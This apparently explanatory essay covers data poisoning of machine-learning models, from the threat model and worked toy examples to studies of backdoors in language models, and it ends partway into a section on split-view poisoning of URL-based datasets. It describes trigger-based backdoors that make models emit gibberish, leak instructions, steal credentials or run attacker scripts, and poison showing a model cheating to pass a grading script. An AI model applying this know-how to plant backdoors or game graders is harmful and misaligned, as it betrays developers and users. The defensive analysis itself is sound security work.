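# Poisoning of training data during collection, storage and loading

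## The threat, and how it differs from attacks on a finished model

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. Changing some of the training examples can be enough, even if the attacker has no access to the model. Those examples often come from places that outsiders can reach, such as public web pages, shared datasets and user submissions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading traffic to software that generated signatures for computer worms. Later attacks have targeted spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

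### How a sample reaches a model

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Training sets those numbers from examples. For a classifier, each example (a sample) pairs an input, say a photograph, with a label, say "stop sign". The training program runs the model on the input, compares the output with the label and computes a number called the loss, which is large when the output is badly wrong. It then works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes that change. Programs usually do this for a small group of samples at a time, a batch, and go through the whole dataset many times over. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write one such step as

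θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (α / |B|) · Σ ∇ℓ( f(xᵢ; θₜ₋₁), yᵢ )

Here θ is the parameters, B is the batch, xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and label of a sample in the batch, and ℓ is the loss. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the step size. Each sample in the batch contributes one term to the sum, so a poisoner who controls a sample controls its term and can use it to influence every parameter in the model.

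When training ends, the developer usually fixes the parameters and deploys the model, which means putting it to work on new inputs that carry no labels. (Some systems keep retraining on what users send them.)

A photograph of a road sign goes through several stages before it affects the loss. Someone posts it on a website, its source. During collection, a program copies it and a worker attaches a label. The file then sits in storage, perhaps for months, on a disk or a rented cloud server. In preprocessing, a script crops the picture, shrinks it to a standard size and turns the pixels into numbers. The data loader, the software that passes stored samples to training in batches, then reads the photograph and may mirror or brighten it at random, which is called augmentation. An attacker who alters the photograph at any of these points alters the same term in the sum above, and the finished parameters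 don't show where the change happened.

The client is the person or organisation that acquires the data and trains the model, and is the poisoner's victim. In federated learning, "client" also means any of the participants who train a shared model together, each on its own data, and send parameter updates to a server that combines them. A client in this second sense may be the poisoner. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that such a participant controls its own samples, labels and updates. It can therefore falsify its updates directly, without altering its data, in an attack called model poisoning.

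### The two attacks, written out

In an evasion attack the model is finished. The attacker has an input x with correct label y and looks for an altered version x′ that the model gets wrong:

choose x′ to maximise ℓ( f(x′; θ), y ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The parameters θ stay fixed. The bound ε keeps the altered input close to the original, for example by limiting how much any pixel can change. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. They use the bound partly for convenience, since a barely altered picture can safely keep the original's label. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls the small-change version a toy game and warns against treating it as a model of real attacks. Real attackers can use cruder methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain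 and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

In a poisoning attack the attacker changes the dataset D into another dataset D′, and the client's own training does the rest:

choose D′ from T(D) to maximise J(θ′), where θ′ = M(D′)

T(D) is the set of altered datasets within the attacker's reach, M is the client's training procedure, and J measures how well the finished model serves the attacker, for example by counting the test inputs it gets wrong. This notation is lightly simplified from Sosnin and colleagues. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a 2022 survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, instead defines θ′ as the parameters that minimise the training loss on the poisoned data. That makes the problem bilevel, meaning that the attacker's optimisation contains the client's. The version with M is closer to practice,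 because real training stops short of an exact minimum and its result depends on random starting values and on the order of the samples.

The nesting takes a lot of computation. An evasion attacker can test a candidate input by running the model once, but a poisoner would in principle have to train a model to test each candidate dataset. Goldblum and colleagues describe shortcuts, such as simulating a few steps of training and working backwards through them, or picking samples whose gradient points the same way as the change the attacker wants. An attacker who cannot see the client's model does this work on a surrogate, a stand-in trained for the purpose, and hopes the result carries over. Exact solutions exist only for very small cases. Sosnin and colleagues wrote the data changes, the training run and the final test as one optimisation problem and found the true worst case for small linear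 models.

Any guarantee against poisoning holds only for the changes in the set T(D). Sosnin and colleagues consider two versions of the set. In the bounded version, the attacker may alter up to n samples, moving each input by at most ε and each label by at most ν. Setting ν to zero gives clean-label poisoning, in which the labels stay correct, and setting ε to zero gives label flipping. In the unbounded version, the attacker may replace n samples with anything.

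*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the same distinction. An evasion attacker searches around one input to a fixed classifier, while a poisoning attacker targets the learning algorithm through its training sample.

### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose a classifier sorts numbers into two classes. Class A has the training points 0 and 2, with a mean of 1, and class B has 8 and 10, with a mean of 9. Training computes the two means and places a threshold midway between them, at 5. The model labels inputs below the threshold as A and inputs above it as B. An attacker wants the model to label 5.5 as A instead of B.

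An attacker using evasion has to lower that input by just over 0.5, to below 5. The threshold doesn't change, so the next person who submits 5.5 still gets B.

A poisoning attacker leaves the input 5.5 unchanged and moves the training point 10 to 12.4. This raises the mean of class B to 10.2 and the threshold to 5.6. The model now classifies 5.5 as A, along with every other unaltered input between 5 and 5.6, no matter who submits it.

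The poisoned point would be hard to spot by eye because, at 12.4, it lies deeper inside class B than before, and a person checking labels would accept its label. The poisoned model also classifies all four original training points correctly, so testing it on those points would not reveal the poisoning.

On the other hand, the attacker has little leverage. Shifting one training point by 2.4 moved the threshold by only 0.6, because the point makes up half of its class mean and the mean makes up half of the threshold. If class B had 1,000 training points, the attacker would have to move one of them by more than 1,000 to push the threshold past 5.5, and anybody who plotted the data would notice. Averaging dilutes a single bad sample, but training a neural network may not. Sosnin and colleagues cite attacks that did severe damage with less than 1% of the training samples.

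The same classifier can illustrate the three goals that Cinà and colleagues distinguish. The attack on 5.5 is targeted because the attacker wants that particular input misclassified, and the errors on other inputs between 5 and 5.6 are a side effect. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker aims to ruin the model for everybody. If the attacker moves the training point at 10 to 32, the threshold rises to 10.5 and the model classifies both original members of class B as A.

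The third goal is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. To illustrate this, we give each sample a second measurement, t, which is 0 in all ordinary data. The model now picks the class with the nearer mean. The attacker adds a single sample to class A, with first measurement 13 and second measurement 12. This moves the mean of class A to (5, 4), while that of class B stays at (9, 0), so the new threshold is 5 + t. For ordinary inputs, where t is 0, the threshold is still 5. But if t is set to 12, the threshold becomes 17, and the model assigns every original member of class B to class A.

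### What the difference means for the victim

The plainest difference is timing. A poisoner acts before or during training, sometimes long before anybody uses the model, while an evasion attacker acts after training. In principle this order favours the client, who could inspect the poisoned data before training on it. Goodfellow notes that defenders usually win when the attacker moves first, because they can train on the attacks. To do that, they must know which samples are attacks, and a client with millions of samples generally does not.

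The two attackers also need different access. An evasion attacker must be able to submit inputs. Knowledge of the model helps, but NIST reports that recent methods succeed with fewer than 1,000 trial queries, and some attacks need no queries at all. Goodfellow shows results in which images built to fool four image classifiers reduced the accuracy of a fifth, which wasn't used to make them, to 6% or less. A poisoner needs a way to write to the training data. NIST considers this hard to get in practice, but notes that someone with modest funds could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. The difficulty depends heavily on who is allowed to supply data, and the incidents NIST documents all involve systems that kept learning from outsiders. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users had manipulated it for less than 24 hours, spammers sent millions of emails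 to mislead Gmail's filter, and attackers submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal until it misclassified that family.

An evasion attack affects the model's output only on the input that carries it, though an attacker can reuse an input that works. Poisoning changes the model's parameters, so the fault remains after the attack. The fault can also carry over to a new model if the client retrains on the same stored data.

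The number of users harmed depends on the attacker's goal as well as the method. Sosnin and colleagues stress that poisoning can influence every parameter and every later prediction, so every user of the model is a possible victim. But a targeted or backdoor attacker deliberately keeps the damage narrow. A single successful evasion can also affect many people if it fools a system such as the filter that decides which advertisements they see.

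The narrow attacks are also more likely to escape notice. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy, so ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it, according to NIST. Cinà and colleagues add that an attacker hired to train the model cannot use indiscriminate poisoning, since the client would test the model and reject it. A competent backdoor leaves accuracy on clean data almost unchanged. Investigators of an evasion attack can examine the inputs that the deployed system received, but investigators of a poisoning attack have to examine the training data, if the client kept a copy.

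An operator can respond to an evasion attack by blocking the offending input or filtering similar ones, although making the model itself resistant takes new training. A poisoned model is faulty from the start, and the thorough repair is to find the bad samples, remove them and train again, which is expensive for a large model. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel (2025), mentions a cheaper option for backdoors, which is to keep the model and check its outputs against a second source, such as another model or, in a self-driving car, a laser sensor.

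### Why a model hardened against altered inputs can still fall to altered data

The standard defence against evasion is adversarial training. In the form given by Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, the client solves

choose θ to minimise Σ max ℓ( f(xᵢ′; θ), yᵢ ), where each xᵢ′ ranges over inputs near xᵢ

In adversarial training, the inner maximum simulates the evasion attacker by altering each training input as harmfully as the bound allows, and the client fits the model to the altered inputs. But the procedure assumes that the original pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are correct. If a poisoner has already tampered with a pair, adversarial training makes the model robust around the false sample just as it does around the genuine ones.

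Poisoning can weaken a guarantee against evasion or make it apply to a wrong answer, as the toy classifier shows. With the threshold at 5, the input 7 has a safety margin of 2, so no smaller change can turn it into an A. Once poisoning has moved the threshold to 5.6, that margin is 1.4. The input 5.5 is now misread as an A with a margin of 0.1, so no change smaller than 0.1 can correct it.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, attacked such margins in neural networks. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning class takes a share p of the votes and the runner-up a share q, then no change to the input smaller than

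r = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) )

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ at 0.25 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the guaranteed radius r is about 0.32. If poisoned training data weaken the vote to 80% against 20%, it falls to about 0.21. The poisoner has then removed a third of the guarantee without changing a single answer.

Mehra and colleagues found that robust training protected a model against poison designed for ordinary training, but not against poison designed for robust training. They first tested poison designed for ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the victim trained in the ordinary way, the poison reduced accuracy on the class under attack from 92.7% to 0.4%. When the victim trained on noisy copies of the images, as users of randomized smoothing do, the same poison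 reduced accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.4%. The researchers then redesigned the attack with robust training in the inner problem. The new poison reduced the average guaranteed radius for the chosen class by more than 30%, although every label was correct and the changes to the images were imperceptible.

The evidence on backdoors looks contradictory at first. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that networks became more vulnerable to backdoors as they became more robust to adversarial examples. But *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports that adversarial training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 0 and 5%.

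Gao and colleagues largely explain the disagreement. On CIFAR-10 they planted a small checkerboard patch as the trigger and trained against changes of up to 12/255 in each pixel's value. The backdoor still worked every time. It stopped working only at 16/255, when the model classified just 70% or so of clean images correctly. Training against small shifts in the position of pixels did far better on the same trigger, with 3% backdoor success and 84% clean accuracy, presumably because such shifts distort a patch. Against a trigger blended faintly over the whole image, training against changes in pixel value worked well, but training against position shifts did not. The defence therefore depends on whether the alterations used in training disrupt the trigger, and the client does not know the trigger. Combining both kinds of alteration reduced average backdoor success on CIFAR-10 from 97% to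 2%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 13 percentage points, a loss few clients would accept as a routine precaution.

### Why a backdoor needs both stages

According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and deployment inputs. The attacker needs both in the two-measurement classifier, because the attack changes the answer only if the training data includes the planted sample and the input has t = 12.

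Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a classifier that screens advertisements for extremist content. An attacker adds a faint visual pattern to some training images labelled as harmless, then adds the same pattern to a banned advertisement so that the classifier will accept it. If the attacker cannot submit that advertisement, perhaps because they cannot afford the space, the backdoor is never used. This second stage, presenting the trigger to the trained model, is not always a serious obstacle. Researchers have used sunglasses as a trigger for face recognition, and because people already wear sunglasses, the trigger can appear without the attacker supplying it.

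Backdoor attacks can look like evasion attacks because both end with an altered input. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the difference is that one backdoor trigger works on practically any input and on any model trained on the poisoned data, while an evasion attacker typically crafts a change for a specific input. A backdoor attacker must alter both the training data and the test input, so a defender can intervene at either point, but a guarantee has to cover both at once. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) builds such guarantees by training on random subsets of the data and adding noise to training inputs, labels and test inputs. Its certificates can combine limits on the number of corrupted samples, the size of each corruption and the change at deployment.

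### Mapping where an attacker could reach the data

To secure a pipeline, a client has to know which of these changes a given outsider or insider could make. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues start from the asset, here the dataset, and ask how much control a weakness would give an attacker over it, whereas most security frameworks start from a known attack and are used to check whether it would work on a given product. They distinguish four degrees of write access. The strongest is making arbitrary changes, followed by making limited changes, then influencing the dataset indirectly through a related asset. The fourth, contributing, means adding data without being able to read or alter anything else.

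For training data, the scheme distinguishes three situations. First, an attacker may contribute samples, for instance by posting images where a client collects them. This requires no access to the client's machines, and it is the least an attacker must be able to do to plant a backdoor. Second, an attacker with more access may permanently change data during collection or in storage. The change affects every later use unless the client restores an earlier version. Third, an attacker may change data temporarily while it is in use, for instance by tampering with augmentation code, and leave the stored files intact.

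The Intel researchers rate the transient change as the most powerful of the three. People may inspect contributed or stored samples, so changes to those have to be subtle. Clients seldom save augmented samples, because storing a fresh copy of the dataset for every pass through training would take enormous space. An attacker who alters samples at that point can therefore make blatant changes. However, the rating assumes that stored files may be inspected, and if nobody looks at them, an attacker who can overwrite them can be just as blatant.

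The table below pairs each of these three capabilities with each stage of the pipeline. Each cell contains a question for the client to answer by naming people, accounts and software, and a note on whether anyone would examine the data afterwards.

| Stage | Contribute samples | Change data permanently | Change data transiently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Who can publish or submit material that the client gathers? | Who can edit or replace material already published? | Does not arise |
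| Collection and labelling | Who can add samples or supply labels? | Who can alter files or labels before the client saves them? | Does not arise |
| Storage and transfer | Who can upload new files? | Who can overwrite existing files? | Who can alter data on the way to the training machines? |
| Preprocessing | Who can feed extra files into the job? | Who can edit the scripts whose output the client saves? | Who can edit steps that run afresh in each training run? |
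| Loading and augmentation | Who can add a data source to the loader's settings? | Can the loader write to the store at all? | Who can edit the loader or the libraries it calls? |

A client who doesn't know whether an attacker had access to the data should assume so until there is a reason to think otherwise. For data that somebody else prepared, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept a documented history of the dataset or the producer's reputation as a reason. Reputation is the weaker reason, since a careful producer can still gather material from a careless source.

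An attacker who controls one part of a dataset has less control over the whole. Suppose a client combines images from a source the attacker runs with images from a trusted archive. The attacker can rewrite the first set, within the limits of what labellers would notice, but cannot read or alter the second. The attacker can therefore only contribute data to the combined dataset, which is still enough for a backdoor.

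The client can usually determine the answer in one cell of the table. Training only has to read the dataset, so the loader's account does not need permission to write to the store. Removing that permission prevents a compromised loader from altering the stored data, but the loader can still alter what it passes to the model during that run.

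## Estimating how little altered data an attacker needs

A client who maps the pipeline in this way usually finds that outsiders can contribute data at more points than anybody has time to check. Which points to check depends on how much altered data an attack needs. Suppose a client is training a language model on 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a hobby forum supplies one million of them. If an attack needs 0.1% of the dataset, the attacker must control 260 million tokens, far more than the forum supplies, so the client can ignore it. But if a few hundred documents are enough, the forum is big enough to hold them, and so is nearly every other source.

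Researchers have expressed how much altered data an attacker needs both as a poison rate, the poisoned share of the training data, and as a poison count, the number of poisoned samples. The two are interchangeable for a dataset of known size, but they lead to different predictions as datasets grow. If an attack needs a fixed rate, the attacker has to write ten times as much when the client collects ten times as much, so the models with the most data are the hardest to poison. If it needs a fixed count, growth makes the client more vulnerable, because the attacker needs no more poisoned samples and has more places to put them.

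### The older answer: a share of the data

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to turn it into an assistant. An outsider has the best chance of reaching the pretraining data, but later training on clean data might remove the effect of whatever the outsider planted.

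Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and let the attacker control 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four attacks still worked after this fine-tuning. One used a trigger that made the models produce gibberish, for up to 100% of prompts. Another used a trigger that made them repeat their confidential instructions. The third needed no trigger and shifted the models' preferences, for example towards one brand of printer, for every user who asked. The fourth, a jailbreak trigger meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, failed because safety training overwrote it, although the trigger still often made the models produce incoherent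 text.

The researchers then lowered the poisoning rate for the gibberish attack. It worked about as well at 0.01% and still clearly survived at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

But every model in the study trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant one million tokens. Nobody could tell from the results whether the attack's success depended on the percentage of altered tokens or on their number.

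### The newer answer: about 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the dataset by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

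As a control, they also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of clean data. That made eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination with three poison counts and three random seeds per count, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers scored the attack by having each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a gap of 50 already means visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the gap exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while with 100 the attack failed at every size. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts showing that the smallest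 model learned the backdoor last and most weakly from 250 documents. With 500, the curves for the four model sizes were nearly identical.

The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues give the share of the training data this makes up for the smallest and largest models. The other figures in the table come from division, and the last column shows how many such documents an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the data.

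| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Somebody who planned for a 0.1% attack on the largest model would have overestimated the attacker's work more than 600 times.

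This gives only limited support to the claim that dataset size doesn't matter, because in the main runs the model and its dataset grew together. Larger models learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge, and that may have offset some real dilution. The controls with half and double the data separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range. The result applies directly to a client who trains a bigger model on proportionally more data, since the researchers tested that situation. They did not test small models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which many developers build. For example, the original 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues copied was trained on a far larger dataset than theirs, whose 100 billion tokens were only about 5% of the original's.

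The researchers also tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger of three invented Latin words. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from saved checkpoints. Runs with different poison rates again reached similar success once the models had trained on the same number of poisoned samples, except when the poison was packed tightly into a few batches, which took more samples to work. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, and a batch yields one step however many poisoned samples it contains. When all 1,024 sequences in each batch were poisoned, the backdoor took hold after four batches, or about 4,100 sequences. The low counts therefore depend on the poison being thinly spread, as it normally would be in material gathered from the web.

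### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to allow a much wider test. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the number of poisoned samples needed for the backdoor to work. With GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, the German backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples in total.

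They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results. With n samples in total, β of them poisoned, the success rate is roughly

S = (2 / n)^(0.9^β)

Solving for β shows that the required count grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 samples adds about five poisoned samples. The formula is only a guide to the trend. It puts the 80% mark at 32 to 37 poisoned samples, below the observed range, and the researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same points.

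Other settings affected the number of poisoned samples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. Cutting the learning rate (the step size α in the training formula) to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. The Llama backdoor almost disappeared when all the poisoned samples came at the start of fine-tuning and enough clean data followed.

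### Why more clean data may not help

Averaging diluted the bad point in the two-class example, but clean data don't seem to dilute a backdoor in a large network. A likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it.

Two results from 2026 suggest that clean data can help the attacker. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to run an extra command that uploads the user's credentials whenever the system date falls in 2026, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean samples independently. Whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned samples and showed no steady relation to their share of the data. A backdoor is easy to catch if the model also misbehaves without the trigger, and whether it did so depended on the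 clean samples. When there were at least as many clean samples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models ran the command on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When there were fewer, only 7 of 27 did.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, created a backdoor by adding clean data. Their poisoned samples showed a model cheating on programming tasks under an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. A model fine-tuned on those samples alone gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time under that instruction, much like a model that had not been fine-tuned. When the researchers added clean samples without the instruction, so that the poison made up 20% of the mixture, the figure rose to 16%, but only when the instruction was present. Their explanation is that if the task and the instruction always appear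 together, the model can associate the bad behaviour with the task in general. Clean examples of the same task rule that out, so the model learns to react to the instruction instead. The experiments used small models and purpose-built datasets, so they don't establish that ordinary web text has this effect, but they do cast doubt on the practice of testing a suspect batch of data by training on it alone.

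### Behaviours that take far more than 250 documents

Gibberish is about the easiest output to teach a model, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They state that they tested only a narrow set of backdoors and did not establish whether these survive realistic later training. In their small trial, 100 corrective examples (German questions answered in English) cut the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and similar training nearly eliminated the one in Pythia. Anthropic adds that nobody knew whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour.

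Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) answered this question for harmful behaviour, at least for small models, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn them into agents that could run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's server. One version of the trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, and another was any file path containing the word "anthropic". They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

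The attack never succeeded with 250 poisoned documents at any of the three model sizes. With 2,500, its highest success rate was 1.4%, in a single run of the largest model. Getting the 4-billion-parameter agent to run the command on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger took a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents. The smaller agents reached 51.9% and 13.1% at that rate. With the rare-punctuation trigger, the largest agent ran the command on only 10.5% of prompts.

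The document counts in the two studies are not quite comparable, because the documents differ in length. Hu and colleagues' rates imply about 200 tokens per document, against 1,680 for Souly and colleagues. Measured in tokens, Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents (about 500,000 tokens) roughly match the 250 in the earlier study. The conclusion still holds after this correction, since 1.4% is close to failure. But a document count is a poor unit for a security policy because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker who is sure of getting one page into a dataset can make that page longer.

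Hu and colleagues also found hints that the number of altered documents alone does not determine success for harder behaviours. With 50,000 altered documents and the punctuation trigger in both cases, success fell from 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens to 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. But each figure comes from a single run, and results at this scale vary widely. Across three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the random seed, success ranged from 24% to 84%.

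The wording of the poison made a larger difference than any of this. The 92.7% came from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, such as a software change note mentioning that a certain path now calls for the download. Documents that showed the attack as a conversation reached 3.2% with the same trigger, the same model and the same 0.1% of the data. An attack that fails at some quantity may therefore succeed with much less poison if it is written better, so the zeros at 250 documents don't show that a client can safely tolerate that many.

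In fine-tuning, backdoors that cause harmful behaviour also take more poisoned samples to install, but the samples' share of the data still matters little. Pallakonda and colleagues counted their credential-stealing backdoor as installed only if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned samples met this threshold, even when those samples made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. That is more than ten times what the German backdoor took in GPT-3.5-turbo, though the model and training method were different. Near the threshold, the outcome depended largely on chance. In one group of four runs with nearly identical training losses, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

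The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that they were in their main experiments, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning, larger models kept proportionally less of a preference planted through public comments. The largest model pretrained in any of these studies has 13 billion parameters, so their pretraining experiments do not cover the sizes that leading developers train.

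### Where the share still decides

An attacker who wants to make a model worse for everybody faces different arithmetic from one who plants a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a portion of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, followed a power law in the poison rate ε:

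Δ ≈ C · ε^a

If the client dilutes the poison tenfold, the damage shrinks by a factor of 10^a. For a smooth training problem that starts from its best solution, the researchers prove that a should generally equal 2, a hundredfold reduction in damage. In their experiments, the exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length. They spend most of the paper looking for an explanation in rare, highly informative examples. They compared poison rates at matched amounts of training, so the experiments alone cannot show whether the damage depends on the rate of poisoned examples or their number. The dependence on the rate comes from their theory, in which the model minimises a weighted mixture of clean and poisoned loss.

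Training on clean text counteracts the general damage from indiscriminate poisoning because it teaches the model to predict clean text. It doesn't counteract a backdoor in this way because the trigger never appears in the clean text. For a client with a very large dataset, indiscriminate poisoning from a small source is therefore a minor concern, but a backdoor from the same source is still a significant one.

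### What clients say about their own data

Long before these results, researchers had complained that poisoning papers gave the attacker too much power. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) tested this complaint by surveying 271 people who work with AI in industry and comparing their answers with the papers that Cinà and colleagues had catalogued. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker could alter 10 to 30% of the training data, and in the other three, even more. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacker could alter at least 10%, and in the other 12, less.

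In a survey, Grosse and colleagues used the share of training data that came from public sources as a proxy for what an outsider could alter. The range that most papers assumed was the rarest in practice, reported by no more than about 11% of respondents. Companies tended to use a lot of public data or very little. About 30% used none, and for another 20% it made up less than 10% of the training data. When asked about direct access, 6.6% of respondents said that third parties could access their training data, and 71.6% said that the data were not accessible. A triggered backdoor also requires access to the deployed system, and 4.7% reported that third parties had both kinds of access. They concluded that research is too generous in what it assumes attackers can do.

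If an attack needs only a few hundred documents, the part of that conclusion about quantity no longer holds, though another part does. Grosse and colleagues noted that an attack needing 5% of the data would reach 40.6% of their respondents. When the attacker needs so few documents, the size of the public share hardly matters, and the relevant group is everyone who uses any public data. By subtraction from the survey's figures, that is about 49% of respondents, including those who didn't know their share. Another 21% gave no answer. The older papers did assume an unusual situation, but that shouldn't reassure a client, since the attacker may not need the 10% that the client is confident of protecting.

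Restricting access to the finished dataset does not undo earlier tampering. Among respondents whose training data outsiders could not access, one in ten had drawn more than three quarters of it from public sources, where someone could have altered it before it was collected. And 48.1% of all respondents fine-tuned models that others had trained, so they also depend on whatever checks the supplier made, if any.

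The argument about access still holds. Anthropic says of its own result that attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting material into a particular training set, and less by the exact number of documents. The low number of documents required leaves a client no worse off if it uses no public data and controls who can write to the data it does use.

The survey also covers many kinds of model besides language models, and the figure of 250 should not be applied to all of them. In a table of 2,500 customer records, 250 altered rows are 10% of the data, the sort of share that Grosse and colleagues found unrealistic. The difference between needing a fixed count of altered rows and needing a fixed share becomes large only in large datasets.

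### What a low count does to checking

Spot checks are nearly useless for finding a few hundred poisoned documents in a large dataset. Suppose the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study are split into 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the client pays people to read 10,000 of them at random. The readers should come across about ten poisoned documents if 0.1% of the dataset's documents are poisoned, but they have only about a 1% chance of seeing even one if 250 are.

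Automatic filters can examine everything, but they have to catch almost all the poisoned documents. In the 72-model study, 100 poisoned documents failed in every configuration. If the client wants no more than that number to get through and an attacker submits 10,000, the filter must remove at least 99% of them. A filter that removes 90% would let 1,000 through.

Most web pages never enter a given training set, and an attacker seldom knows which ones will, so the attacker usually has to plant more pages than the attack needs. If each planted page has a 2% chance of ending up in the final data, the attacker has to plant 12,500 pages to get an average of 250 into it. If the attacker can find out which addresses the client will download, or when, planting 250 pages may be enough.

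## Downloading datasets published as lists of web addresses

Many of the largest image datasets are published as tables that give a web address and a caption for each image. The images stay on the websites where the maintainer found them, and each client downloads them separately. If the content at an address changes between the maintainer's visit and a client's download, the client trains on the new content with the old caption.

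In split-view poisoning, an attacker serves the client different content from what the maintainer saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack and measured how many clients it could have reached. The measurements date from 2022 and 2023, and prices, datasets and download tools have changed since.

### Why maintainers publish addresses instead of images

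Some datasets are published as lists of web addresses partly because of their size. CommonPool, published by the research project DataComp, is a list of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions. According to DataComp's download instructions, the images take up about 450 terabytes, while the table of addresses and captions takes up 3 terabytes.

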